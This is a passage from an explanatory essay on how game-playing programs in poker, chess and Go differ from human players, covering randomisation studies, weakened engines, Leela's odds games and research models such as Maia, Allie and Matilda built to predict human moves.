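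A player can bluff at the right frequency and still be predictable. One who bluffs exactly every third time has the same average as a program that bluffs at random with probability one third, but an attentive opponent would know when the next bluff was coming. KL divergence would not reflect this difference if it were computed only from the overall probabilities in each situation. To detect it, the human model would have to include the player's previous hands.

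Long records can also mislead. Haaf and colleagues report that Pluribus became more cautious after winning or losing a hand, and propose using such patterns as "behavioral signatures" to identify machines. But Pluribus followed a fixed strategy, and everyone started each hand with the same number of chips, so the previous result should not have affected its play. Seating may explain the pattern. Players move one seat each hand. They win or lose more often in some seats than others, and some seats call for more caution, so the last result partly predicts the next seat. A statistical model that doesn't fully account for seating could make its effect look like a reaction to the last hand.

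### How well people randomise

People are bad at producing random sequences. Willem Wagenaar reviewed the early experiments in 1972 and found that, in most of them, people switched between options too often and avoided long runs. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found in 1992 that people came closer to random when playing against an opponent who could exploit a pattern than when an experimenter asked them to imitate a coin. Asking people to imitate a coin may therefore understate how well they can randomize.

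Professional athletes do better. Mark Walker and John Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), studied serves in ten major tennis matches. A server who wins more points by serving to one side should serve there more often, until the receiver adjusts and the advantage disappears. Servers won points at about the same rate on both sides, as an equilibrium requires, but they switched sides too often to be truly random.

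In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. Success rates were again about equal across the players' choices, and this time the choices showed no pattern from one kick to the next. Avoiding a pattern is probably easier for penalty takers, who may wait weeks between kicks, than for tennis players, who often serve again within a minute. Poker players also make their choices in quick succession, and they have to keep track of different frequencies for a huge number of situations.

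Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested world-class poker players, bridge professionals, footballers and students in simple games that called for mixed strategies, and reported in 2010 that none of the groups came close to the equilibrium. They thought the most likely explanation was that professionals couldn't transfer their skill to an unfamiliar game. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of how well these players randomise at a poker table, but it suggests they have learned particular habits rather than a general ability to be random.

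### Would a die make it fair?

A player can randomise by rolling a die, although Elias called randomising a matter of execution, which makes it sound like a mechanical skill, similar to clicking accurately in StarCraft. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reproduces a professional's checklist that includes using a marker on a chip to choose between actions. A player can even use their private cards, for instance by bluffing with a certain weak hand only when it contains a heart, because the shuffle has already randomised the suits and the opponent can't see them.

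But a die only helps a player carry out a decision already made. A player can use one to bluff one time in three, but must already know that one in three is right for a bet the size of the pot and nearly one in two for a bet fifty times as large. In real hands, the player also has to decide which cards make good bluffs and how the answer changes with each new shared card. Libratus and Pluribus used their computing power to work out this strategy.

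Randomising is partly mechanical, and a tournament could test how much the mechanical part matters by giving the human players dice. If they then did much better, their main problem would have been keeping to their chosen frequencies. The matches against Libratus and Pluribus don't show whether it was, because the professionals may have differed from the programs both in the frequencies they chose and in how closely they kept to them. Imprecise randomising probably matters less than Elias suggests, since an opponent needs hundreds of revealed hands to detect a small error in frequency, while a badly chosen bet can lose money at once.

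### What professionals took from the programs

Brown says that professional players now all train with bots, and that this has become a big industry. A common tool is the *solver*, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play for a situation the user enters. He also says that the professionals who lost to Libratus planned to overbet more afterward, and that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Top players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason.

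This account comes from someone who built the programs, and it doesn't include a count like the one Shin and colleagues made for Go. The professional's checklist is consistent with it, though. Besides the marked chip, the checklist includes finding the best mix between two actions and deciding how many bet sizes a situation needs, such as 30% and 90% of the pot. A player who works through it is trying to do by hand roughly what Pluribus did before each action.

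Overbets, like the fifth-line shoulder hit in Go, have presumably become less surprising as people took them up. Accurate frequencies should be harder to copy. A player can start overbetting after seeing it done once, but matching the frequencies means learning the right proportions for thousands of situations and keeping to them for hours without falling into a pattern. Solvers have probably brought human frequencies closer to the programs' without fully matching them. Measuring the remaining difference would take long records of recent professional play with everyone's cards visible.

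## Chess: engines that stay unlike people when they are weakened

Chess programs, or *engines*, have been far stronger than any person since about 2005, so anyone who wants an even game against one has to weaken it. The usual way is to make it calculate less, which directly affects its choice of moves. Even so, a 2020 comparison with millions of human moves showed that an engine weakened to club strength doesn't play like a club player.

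### How engines choose moves

Stockfish, for years the leading engine, works through its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leaves it best off if both sides play well. *Alpha-beta pruning* lets it skip most of the positions. If one move keeps the game level and another lets the opponent win a knight, Stockfish can reject the second move without checking whether a different reply would win its queen. Rules written by experts used to produce the scores, and a small neural network now does.

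Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search combines the two much as AlphaGo's did. Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluates each one more thoroughly.

Limiting how many moves ahead either engine looks, or how many positions it examines, makes it weaker. Leela also has weaker versions that its developers saved earlier in training. A designer can instead make an engine play an occasional bad move or start the game without one of its pieces.

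### Equal strength, different moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how often weakened engines choose the same move a person chose. It used games from the free chess site Lichess, sorted into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. Each band supplied about 500,000 positions, not counting each side's first five moves or any moves made in severe time trouble.

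"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" tests Stockfish at search depths of 1 to 15 half-moves (single moves by one player) and eight versions of Leela from different stages of training. For comparison, it introduces Maia, a network similar to Leela's that learned to predict human moves instead of winning ones. Each of Maia's nine versions learned from 12 million games in one rating band.

| Program | Best move-matching accuracy | Rating band where it did best |
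|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, midway | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

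Cutting Stockfish's search from depth 15 to depth 5 makes it easier for a weak player to beat, but also makes it play less like that player. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. Leela's accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings, and one version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Only Maia was most accurate near the ratings it had learned from. Its lowest accuracy, 46%, equalled the highest of any other engine.

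The engines' scores, though modest, slightly overstate how humanlike they are. All the programs matched human moves more often in positions with one clearly best move, such as recapturing a piece, because any competent player finds it. This is also one reason why agreeing with an engine doesn't prove that a player cheated. Maia's score of about 50% is better than it looks. People of the same rating often play different moves in the same position, so no program that predicts a single move could come near 100%.

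The programs' agreement with one another shows that playing strength explains little of the difference between weakened engines and people. Stockfish at depth 5 chose the same move as the 1100-rated Maia in 38% of positions. The 1100-rated and 1900-rated Maias agreed in 65%, despite the large gap in skill between the players they had learned from. That difference of 27 percentage points is wide, although real players at those two levels probably agree less often than the Maias do, because each Maia predicts the most popular move and so leaves out individual habits.

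A rating reflects how much a player's mistakes hurt their results overall, so two players can have the same rating but make different mistakes. An engine with a depth limit calculates nearly everything within a few moves and nothing beyond. People overlook things at any depth, but they may follow a single forcing line many moves ahead, and they know from experience that certain slow attacks are dangerous. The shallow engine will punish a careless capture every time and then allow an attack that a club player would have seen coming. An early version of Leela isn't much like a beginner either, because it learned from games against itself when its play was little better than random.

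Making a chess engine err at random doesn't make it play like a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict when a person was about to blunder, defining a blunder as a move that loses at least ten percentage points of winning chances. The network clearly outperformed simpler methods, so human blunders depend considerably on the position. An engine that errs at random may give away a piece in a quiet position and then solve a problem that most people would have failed to solve.

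### Playing without calculation

Searching ahead makes a program's moves less like a human's. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia a very small search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A designer might therefore try removing search altogether.

Limiting how many positions a program can examine during a game wouldn't make it play like a person, because it can do its calculating beforehand. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce Stockfish's ratings of moves. It plays normal chess at grandmaster level without any search, so the limit wouldn't affect it. It does rely heavily on familiar positions, and its play drops towards amateur level if the pieces start in a shuffled order.

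Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts inside this network. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper layers, closer to the final choice of move. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". This is evidence about how the network stores information, but only weak evidence about whether its moves look strange, because a network that has already used a concept to rate the moves doesn't have to keep it in readable form.

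People probably calculate very little, at least in games they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 variations on games like noughts and crosses and studied over 1,000 people in several experiments. In one, 238 people read the rules and estimated who would win, without playing. A model could reproduce these estimates by simulating about six games, looking one move ahead on each turn and choosing moves with some randomness.

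The model explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A version that searched about five moves deep and scored positions in a more refined way explained 65%, and a shallow version without the randomness explained only 53%. A shallow search alone was therefore not enough to resemble people, and a chess engine with a depth limit typically lacks the randomness. The comparison with chess is limited because these were beginners judging simple games, whereas experienced chess players recognise thousands of patterns.

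### AlphaZero's sacrifices and edge pawns

AlphaZero learned chess without human games and beat Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, though critics disputed the conditions. Its style soon became as famous as the result. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes it advancing the pawns on the edges of the board, giving up its queen for a long-term advantage, and valuing its king's safety less than people do.

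An edge pawn that gets close to the enemy king can take away its escape squares for the rest of the game, but beginners learn to leave edge pawns on their starting squares because they do little to control the centre and often shelter their own king. People also find long-term sacrifices difficult. Most players count a queen as nine pawns and want to see what they will get for it. Nobody can calculate thirty moves ahead, so when the benefit comes that late, the player has to trust a general impression. AlphaZero had no table of piece values and always worked from an estimate of its chances, so it needed no special justification for giving up a queen.

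Oddly, many commentators found this style more human than that of other engines. They were presumably comparing it with programs that rarely sacrificed material, and AlphaZero's attacks reminded them of daring human players. The move-matching results partly support their view, since the best version of Leela matched human moves more often than any version of Stockfish did, though much less often than Maia.

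### Strategic tension

Famous games are poor evidence of a general difference in style because people choose them for being unusual. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) instead compares 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela.

They turned every position into a network. Its points are the pieces and the contested empty squares. A link joins two pieces if one could capture the other or recapture on its square, and joins a piece to an empty square if the piece could capture an enemy that moved there. *Strategic tension* is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, of the matrix that records these links. It measures how quickly the number of possible routes through the network grows as the routes get longer:

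$$\text{number of routes with } n \text{ steps} \approx C\,\lambda_1^{\,n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Three pieces linked in a chain have a tension of about 1.41. If the two end pieces are also linked to each other, the tension rises to 2. High tension therefore means that many pieces threaten and protect one another, and that a single capture could set off a series of others.

Tension peaked higher in the grandmasters' games, around move 20, when players tend to run out of memorised openings. It then fell quickly as they exchanged pieces. In the engines' games, tension peaked lower but lasted much longer. Captures made up about 20% of the human moves and 13% of the engines'.

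High tension doesn't mean good play, because games made of random moves had the highest tension of all. Among people, the total over a game rose steadily with rating, so the engines' higher tension might reflect greater strength rather than inhuman play. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't clearly separate stronger play from artificial play. When they compared people with very shallow versions of Stockfish of about the same strength, the engine's games still had more tension, but they call their estimates of the engine's strength coarse.

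The two sets of games also differed in time controls and openings. The engines had about two hours each, while the grandmasters in the main comparison played rapid and blitz. Slower human games had more tension. Engine tournaments often impose openings that the engines would not have chosen.

We also can't infer from this result how an engine would play against a person. When the researchers paired a very weak version of Stockfish with increasingly strong ones, tension fell as the gap in strength widened, because the stronger side took control and simplified. An engine playing a person from the normal starting position can do the same, and it has a reason to keep the game complicated only if it starts from a losing position.

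### Giving grandmasters a piece

In *odds* games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela's volunteer developers have built versions of the engine for these games, and since late 2024 they have beaten grandmasters from positions that textbooks treat as lost. The table lists time limits as each player's starting minutes plus the seconds added after every move.

| Opponent | What Leela gave up | Time limit | Result for Leela |
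|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Jerusalem club event, no grandmasters | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
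| Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 14–20 |

The match with Lenderman was unofficial and appears in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). Liang's score comes from *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Nakamura was the world number two when he lost at knight odds (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025). The extra rook made less difference than he expected (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on his home computers.

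Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the Jerusalem result and the total against top-50 grandmasters. That total probably includes Nakamura's games. Xiong won a $300 prize for being the first to finish ahead at queen-for-knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that no other grandmaster who tried came close to an even score.

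More time helps people a great deal. Liang lost six of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but none of his four games at other time controls. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, playing at classical speed with an extra knight, led 4–3 after seven of eight games, according to a forum post by Kaufman that Blass (2025) quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman's project estimates that at rook odds, Leela performs about 600 rating points worse against people with 90 minutes than against people with three. Even so, Leela won most of its games in Jerusalem, where it moved at blitz speed and its opponents had hours to think. Their ratings averaged 2166, far below a grandmaster's.

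### How Leela plays when it is behind

Leela avoids trades. Kaufman explains that a side behind by eight units of material to nine is better off than one behind by four to five. Strong players know this too, but Leela follows the principle further than most would. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, shows it retreating a knight to a worse square just to avoid a trade. The article also shows odd pawn formations that human players have little experience with.

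At queen-for-knight odds, the engine often closes the position so that the opponent can't easily make progress without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. In Jerusalem, most of its wins came from deep complications in which the opponent eventually missed something, and few from obvious blunders.

Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some players who lost scored over 90%. These figures exaggerate how precisely the winners had to play, because the measure is based on changes in winning chances, and a player who is a rook ahead can make small concessions without reducing those chances much. But the figures show that a few lapses were enough to lose.

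This style depends on Leela allowing for mistakes by its opponent, which ordinary search makes difficult. When a search assumes the best replies, every move scores as a loss, and a trap rates no higher than a dull defence. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that more calculation improved Leela's odds play only up to a point, beyond which it began to play like a normal engine and lost more often. Its operators therefore capped it at about 800 positions a move for queen odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

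Joshi's remedy was to let Leela calculate deeply for itself but only shallowly for its opponent. The search explores each opposing position normally for a fixed number of visits, then freezes the results. From then on it picks the opponent's reply $a$ at random with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{N_{\text{frozen}}(a)}{\sum_b N_{\text{frozen}}(b)},$$

where $N_{\text{frozen}}(a)$ is the number of visits to that reply before the freeze.

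Suppose Leela is considering a trap. After ten visits, the search has tried a natural but losing reply seven times and the correct reply three times. If Leela would score 90% after the natural reply and 10% after the correct one, the trap's average value is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. An ordinary search would keep focusing on the correct reply until the trap's value fell to about 10%, and would then choose a safe move worth 30%.

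Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

AlphaStar also got weaker when DeepMind loosened its cap on actions, for reasons that remain uncertain. The cause of Leela's decline is fairly clear: its search assumed perfect replies, and the decline disappeared once that assumption was removed.

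Leela's volunteers also trained the odds network on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. These games helped Leela learn which positions people handle badly. DeepMind had nearly the opposite purpose when it used human games to pull AlphaStar towards human strategies. Training with a model of human play therefore doesn't necessarily make a program human-like, because the effect depends on whether the program has to copy the human moves or beat them.

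Libratus and Pluribus mostly avoided exploiting their opponents because doing so would have made them exploitable. Leela does exploit its opponents, and it is exploitable as a result. It plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50% despite the odds, so it often accepts a draw by repetition when it is still behind. A reader of Kaufman's thread, rated 2082 on Lichess, drew three games in a row at rook odds. In two of them he blocked the position with pawns and spent most of the game moving his king back and forth between two squares.

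### What grandmasters could learn

Xiong had a losing record on his first day against the queen-for-knight bot. He said afterwards that playing many one-minute games against the full queen-odds version had helped him prepare, so people can get better at playing against this style. Schut and colleagues asked whether people could also learn to find AlphaZero's moves.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for *concepts*, patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the lines it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not contain, and collected chess positions to illustrate each one. Four grandmasters tried to find the best move in a set of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article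 on Lichess, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The scores below are not matched to names.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 42% |
| B | 33% | 58% |
| C | 25% | 42% |
| D | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each test had very few positions. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players gained five, three, two and one correct answers, which raised their combined score from 13 to 24 out of 52. In the later published version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

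All four players also studied the solutions, so there was no control group to measure how much they would have improved through practice alone. They may have learned the concepts, or something more general, such as to look harder at moves they would normally dismiss. Either would count as learning from AlphaZero, but only the first would mean that people had learned its ideas.

After seeing only a few examples, some of the world's best players began to find moves they had been missing, so the moves were probably not beyond human ability. Leela's habit of complicating the position when it is a rook down may be harder to adopt, because a player who refuses a trade then has to survive the complications that follow.

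## Chess and Go programs built to choose human moves

Maia, a network trained to predict human chess moves, plays more like people than any weakened engine does, but it doesn't play as well as strong players. Its weakest versions seem to play better than the people they learned from, because individual mistakes average out. However, the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in the fastest games. Go programs that only imitated top players likewise never rose above the level of a middling expert. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method intended to make programs both strong and human-like. It limits strategy directly by penalizing moves that people rarely play.

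### A price on unusual moves

The program needs an imitation policy $\pi_H$ and an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the result it can expect from move $a$ in position $s$. It then looks for the policy $\pi_P$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi_P(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_P \,\|\, \pi_H).$$

The first part is the average result. The second is the KL divergence from human play multiplied by a weight, λ, which works as the price of one bit of strangeness. The best policy turns out to be

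$$\pi_P(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_H(a \mid s)\; 2^{\,Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Whenever one move's expected result is better than another's by λ, the program doubles the odds that people give it over the other.

Suppose again that people play move A seven times in eight and move B once in eight, and that A wins 50% of the time and B wins 60%.

| λ | How often the program plays B |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 12.5%, as people do |
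| 1 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.025 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

A program with a very large λ copies people, mistakes included, while one with a very small λ plays the best move it can find, however odd. The penalty is largest for rare moves. Move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, carries a penalty of 13.3 bits before it is multiplied by λ. If people nearly always played one other move instead, a program with λ = 0.05 would choose Move 37 half the time only if it raised the chance of winning by about 66 percentage points. With λ = 0.01, about 13 points would be enough.

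DeepMind applied a similar penalty while training AlphaStar. Jacob and colleagues apply theirs when the program chooses a move, so a designer can change λ without retraining the network. They wrote this exact objective for the board game Diplomacy, but in chess and Go they used ordinary tree search, which already does nearly the same thing.

### Tree search as a pull towards human play

In the standard version of the search that AlphaGo used, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

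$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_H(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a},$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations so far from the position, $N_a$ is the number that tried move $a$, and $c$ is a constant that the designer sets. The program's final policy is each move's share of the simulations, $\pi_P(a \mid s) = N_a/N$. After a few simulations of a move, its bonus is therefore roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{\pi_H(a \mid s)}{\pi_P(a \mid s)}.$$

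A move gets a large bonus when the search has tried it less often than people would play it. Because the search always goes to the highest total, the totals gradually even out. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the resulting shares approximately maximise

$$\sum_a \pi_P(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_P), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N},$$

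where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. (They use natural logarithms instead of bits, which changes only the scale of λ.) The rule's inventors had arrived at it by hand, without this objective in mind.

The search's penalty on moves that the human model rates as unlikely shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of simulations $N$ grows, so a hundred times as many simulations cut it to about a tenth. In the example with moves A and B, and with $c = 2$, the program gives B about 18% of its simulations after 50, 76% after 5,000 and 98% after 500,000. AlphaGo's search was closer to the last of these, so its human model had little influence by the time it moved. A designer who wants human moves can run fewer simulations or raise $c$.

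The order of the two policies in the divergence is also reversed. The first objective penalizes a program for playing moves that people rarely play, while tree search penalizes it for neglecting moves that people do play. Jacob and colleagues did not find the difference critical for their purposes, but it matters a great deal for moves like Move 37. With both divergences in bits, a move that people play once in 10,000 times needs an advantage of about 13λ under the first objective before the program plays it half the time, and a one-in-a-million move needs about 20λ. Under the reversed divergence used in tree search, both need only about 3λ. The penalty in tree search therefore does little to prevent a very rare move once the search has found that the move is good.

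### Stronger and more human, up to a point

Jacob and colleagues gave their programs only 50 simulations per move and varied $c$. In chess they used Maia as the imitation policy, and in Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They measured how often each searching program predicted the human's move, then had it play 1,000 games at each setting against the same network without search. The table shows the results for the 1900-rated Maia and for Go, counting a draw as half a win.

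| $c$ | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against the network alone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

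As $c$ fell to 2, the programs became stronger and better at predicting human moves. Below 2, they kept getting stronger but predicted less accurately, and at 0.5 their predictions were worse than those of the network alone. Earlier researchers had found that search made Maia less accurate, but Jacob and colleagues point out that this work used a standard engine's settings, which are meant for winning.

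Extra strength can make a program play more like a human because people calculate too, and a network that only imitates them misses some of what they see. The results fit this explanation, with larger gains for higher-rated players. The best setting added 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. In the 1900 group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 1.7 in ten-minute games, where people have more time to think. The searching programs also gave better probabilities to the moves people played, lowering the average surprisal of those moves by 1.5% in chess and 2% in Go.

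These gains in prediction are small, though well outside the margin of error, and the gain in strength is much larger. The searching chess program still scored 86% at $c = 2$ when both sides chose their most probable moves more often. This check matters because the network without search had picked its moves at random according to its probabilities, so it played some poor ones that could have inflated the gain. A score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points, roughly the gap between Maia and the people it imitates. Search therefore probably brought Maia close to their level, though nobody tested this version against people.

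KataGo, a leading Go program, often chooses different moves from professionals when it isn't steered toward human play. Jacob and colleagues tested three of its networks, from strong amateur to superhuman level, and found that they matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves.

### Better models of human play

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million online blitz games to predict a person's next move, how long the person would think about it, and when the person would resign. Allie's search is limited, much as a depth limit restricts Stockfish, but the limit varies with the predicted thinking time. It runs more simulations in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, with an average of 50 per move.

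An experiment tested Allie and other versions of it in 7,483 games with 2,412 people. Allie's strength differed from that of its opponents, who were rated from 1000 to 2600, by an average of only 49 rating points. Search mainly affected Allie's strength, and raised its accuracy at matching human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, holds the current record. It matched 57.1% of human moves on the same test positions without search, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 53.7% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess.

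The original Maia took only the current position as input, while Maia-3 also takes the previous seven. Adding these raised a small version's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, a larger gain than Jacob and colleagues got from search. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. Recent moves may help by showing what a player is planning or how good the player is. Monroe and colleagues favour the second explanation because the history helped most with weaker players.

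They also think that accuracy in predicting the moves of weak and average players has nearly reached its ceiling, at around 50%, because those players are inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for choosing moves are harder to model. Maia-3 improved most on strong players, by up to five points over earlier programs without search.

### Asking an engine what a grandmaster will do

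Maia-3 still has trouble predicting the moves of the very best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tries to improve its predictions with a conventional engine, Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes the 16 moves it rates most likely for a human, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network called Matilda uses those evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The network learns from human games how much weight to give the evaluations when predicting strong players' moves.

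| Player's rating | Test positions | Reduction in average surprisal compared with Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% |
| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 11.9% |
| Above 3000 | 36,650 | 21.9% |

In blitz games above 3000, Matilda's move-matching accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3.

The jump at 2800 is partly due to how the experiment was set up, so it may not mark the point where calculation starts to matter. Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for every position above 2800, but between 2500 and 2800 he supplied them only for the slower rapid games, a few per cent of the total. In rapid games between 2700 and 2800, Matilda reduced surprisal by 6.8%, compared with 0.4% in blitz. Some of that larger gain may be because Maia-3 trained only on blitz, but the table can't show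 that engine evaluations would be useless below 2800.

The rise within the top three bands is more informative, because Matilda had evaluations in all of them. But Maia-3 is also a weak baseline there, since it was trained on few games above 2600 and can't reliably distinguish a 2700 player from a 3200 one. To separate the causes, Carlson trained two smaller versions of Matilda on the same games, one with evaluations and one without. The version without them barely improved on Maia-3. Adding evaluations reduced surprisal by 2.3%, 5.1% and 9.6% in the three bands, so they helped more as the players got stronger.

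Matilda improved by moving closer to Stockfish. When players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top-ranked move, Matilda's surprisal was 34.5% lower than Maia-3's, but when they chose another move, it was 3.8% higher. In a sample of about 49,000 such positions, players chose the top-ranked move roughly half the time, so favouring it improves predictions on average. However, human play is recognisable by the moves on which people and engines differ, and Matilda predicts those slightly worse. A designer who wanted an opponent with human weaknesses might prefer Maia-3, despite its lower accuracy.

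### What matching single moves leaves out

Move-matching accuracy measures only a program's first choice, so a program that always plays the most popular human move scores the same as one that plays each move as often as humans do.

Over a whole game, a program that always played the move its model considers most likely for a human would be very easy to tell from a human. If people choose that move 57% of the time, and each choice is independent, a person would choose it 40 times in a row about once in six billion attempts.

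Drawing moves at random from the predicted probabilities, as Allie does when it plays without search, solves this problem but can create another. Suppose half of all players would attack on the left in some position and half on the right. A program that draws afresh on every move may start one attack, switch to the other and then switch back. Few people would play that whole sequence, even though each move in it is common. A model given the earlier moves can learn to continue the attack it started, which is another reason to include them in its input. Scoring moves one at a time doesn't test whether the program has learned this.

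Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that accuracy penalises natural human variety and does not measure consistency over time. They adapted Maia-2, an earlier model in the family, to 16 twentieth-century champions, then added a search of 100 simulations, which cut average accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%.

They also compared the overall mix of moves. They reduced each change on the board to a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into 225 cells, and counted how often the program's and the champion's moves fell in each. They then compared these counts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. The search reduced the divergence between the program and the champions from 0.141 to 0.101. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by 0.046 on average.

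This is good evidence that the two measures can disagree, but weaker evidence that the searching program captured anyone's style. Very different moves can fall in the same cell, so a program can reproduce a champion's mix while missing most of the champion's moves. The version without search also always played its first choice, which narrows its mix. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may just have smoothed the distribution. A loss of 19 percentage points in accuracy is hard to explain as natural variety, and we would expect such a loss from Jacob and colleagues' results if the search pulls too weakly towards human moves.

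### Superhuman and human-like at once

Nobody has yet shown that one program can both play at a superhuman level and choose human moves. Allie reached a rating of about 2500 on the chess site Lichess, which is better than 99.6% of the site's players but well below the best. Carlson measured how well Matilda predicts moves but did not measure how well it plays. Monroe and colleagues used the design behind Maia-3 to make the engine Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They take this as a sign that human compatibility and performance need not conflict. But Leela's network learned from engine games and Maia-3 learned from human games, so they are different players that share a design.

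The closest candidate is a Go network that KataGo's developers released in July 2024. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes it as trained to predict players of all ranks and periods. According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, it can imitate a chosen rank, or professionals of a chosen year back to 1800. It normally runs alongside KataGo's own network, and the release notes say the pair can also play in a human style at a strong level. A later version of KataGo included settings that the developers describe as giving "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman) play" while keeping some of the human bias, but they give no match results or accuracy figures with this description.

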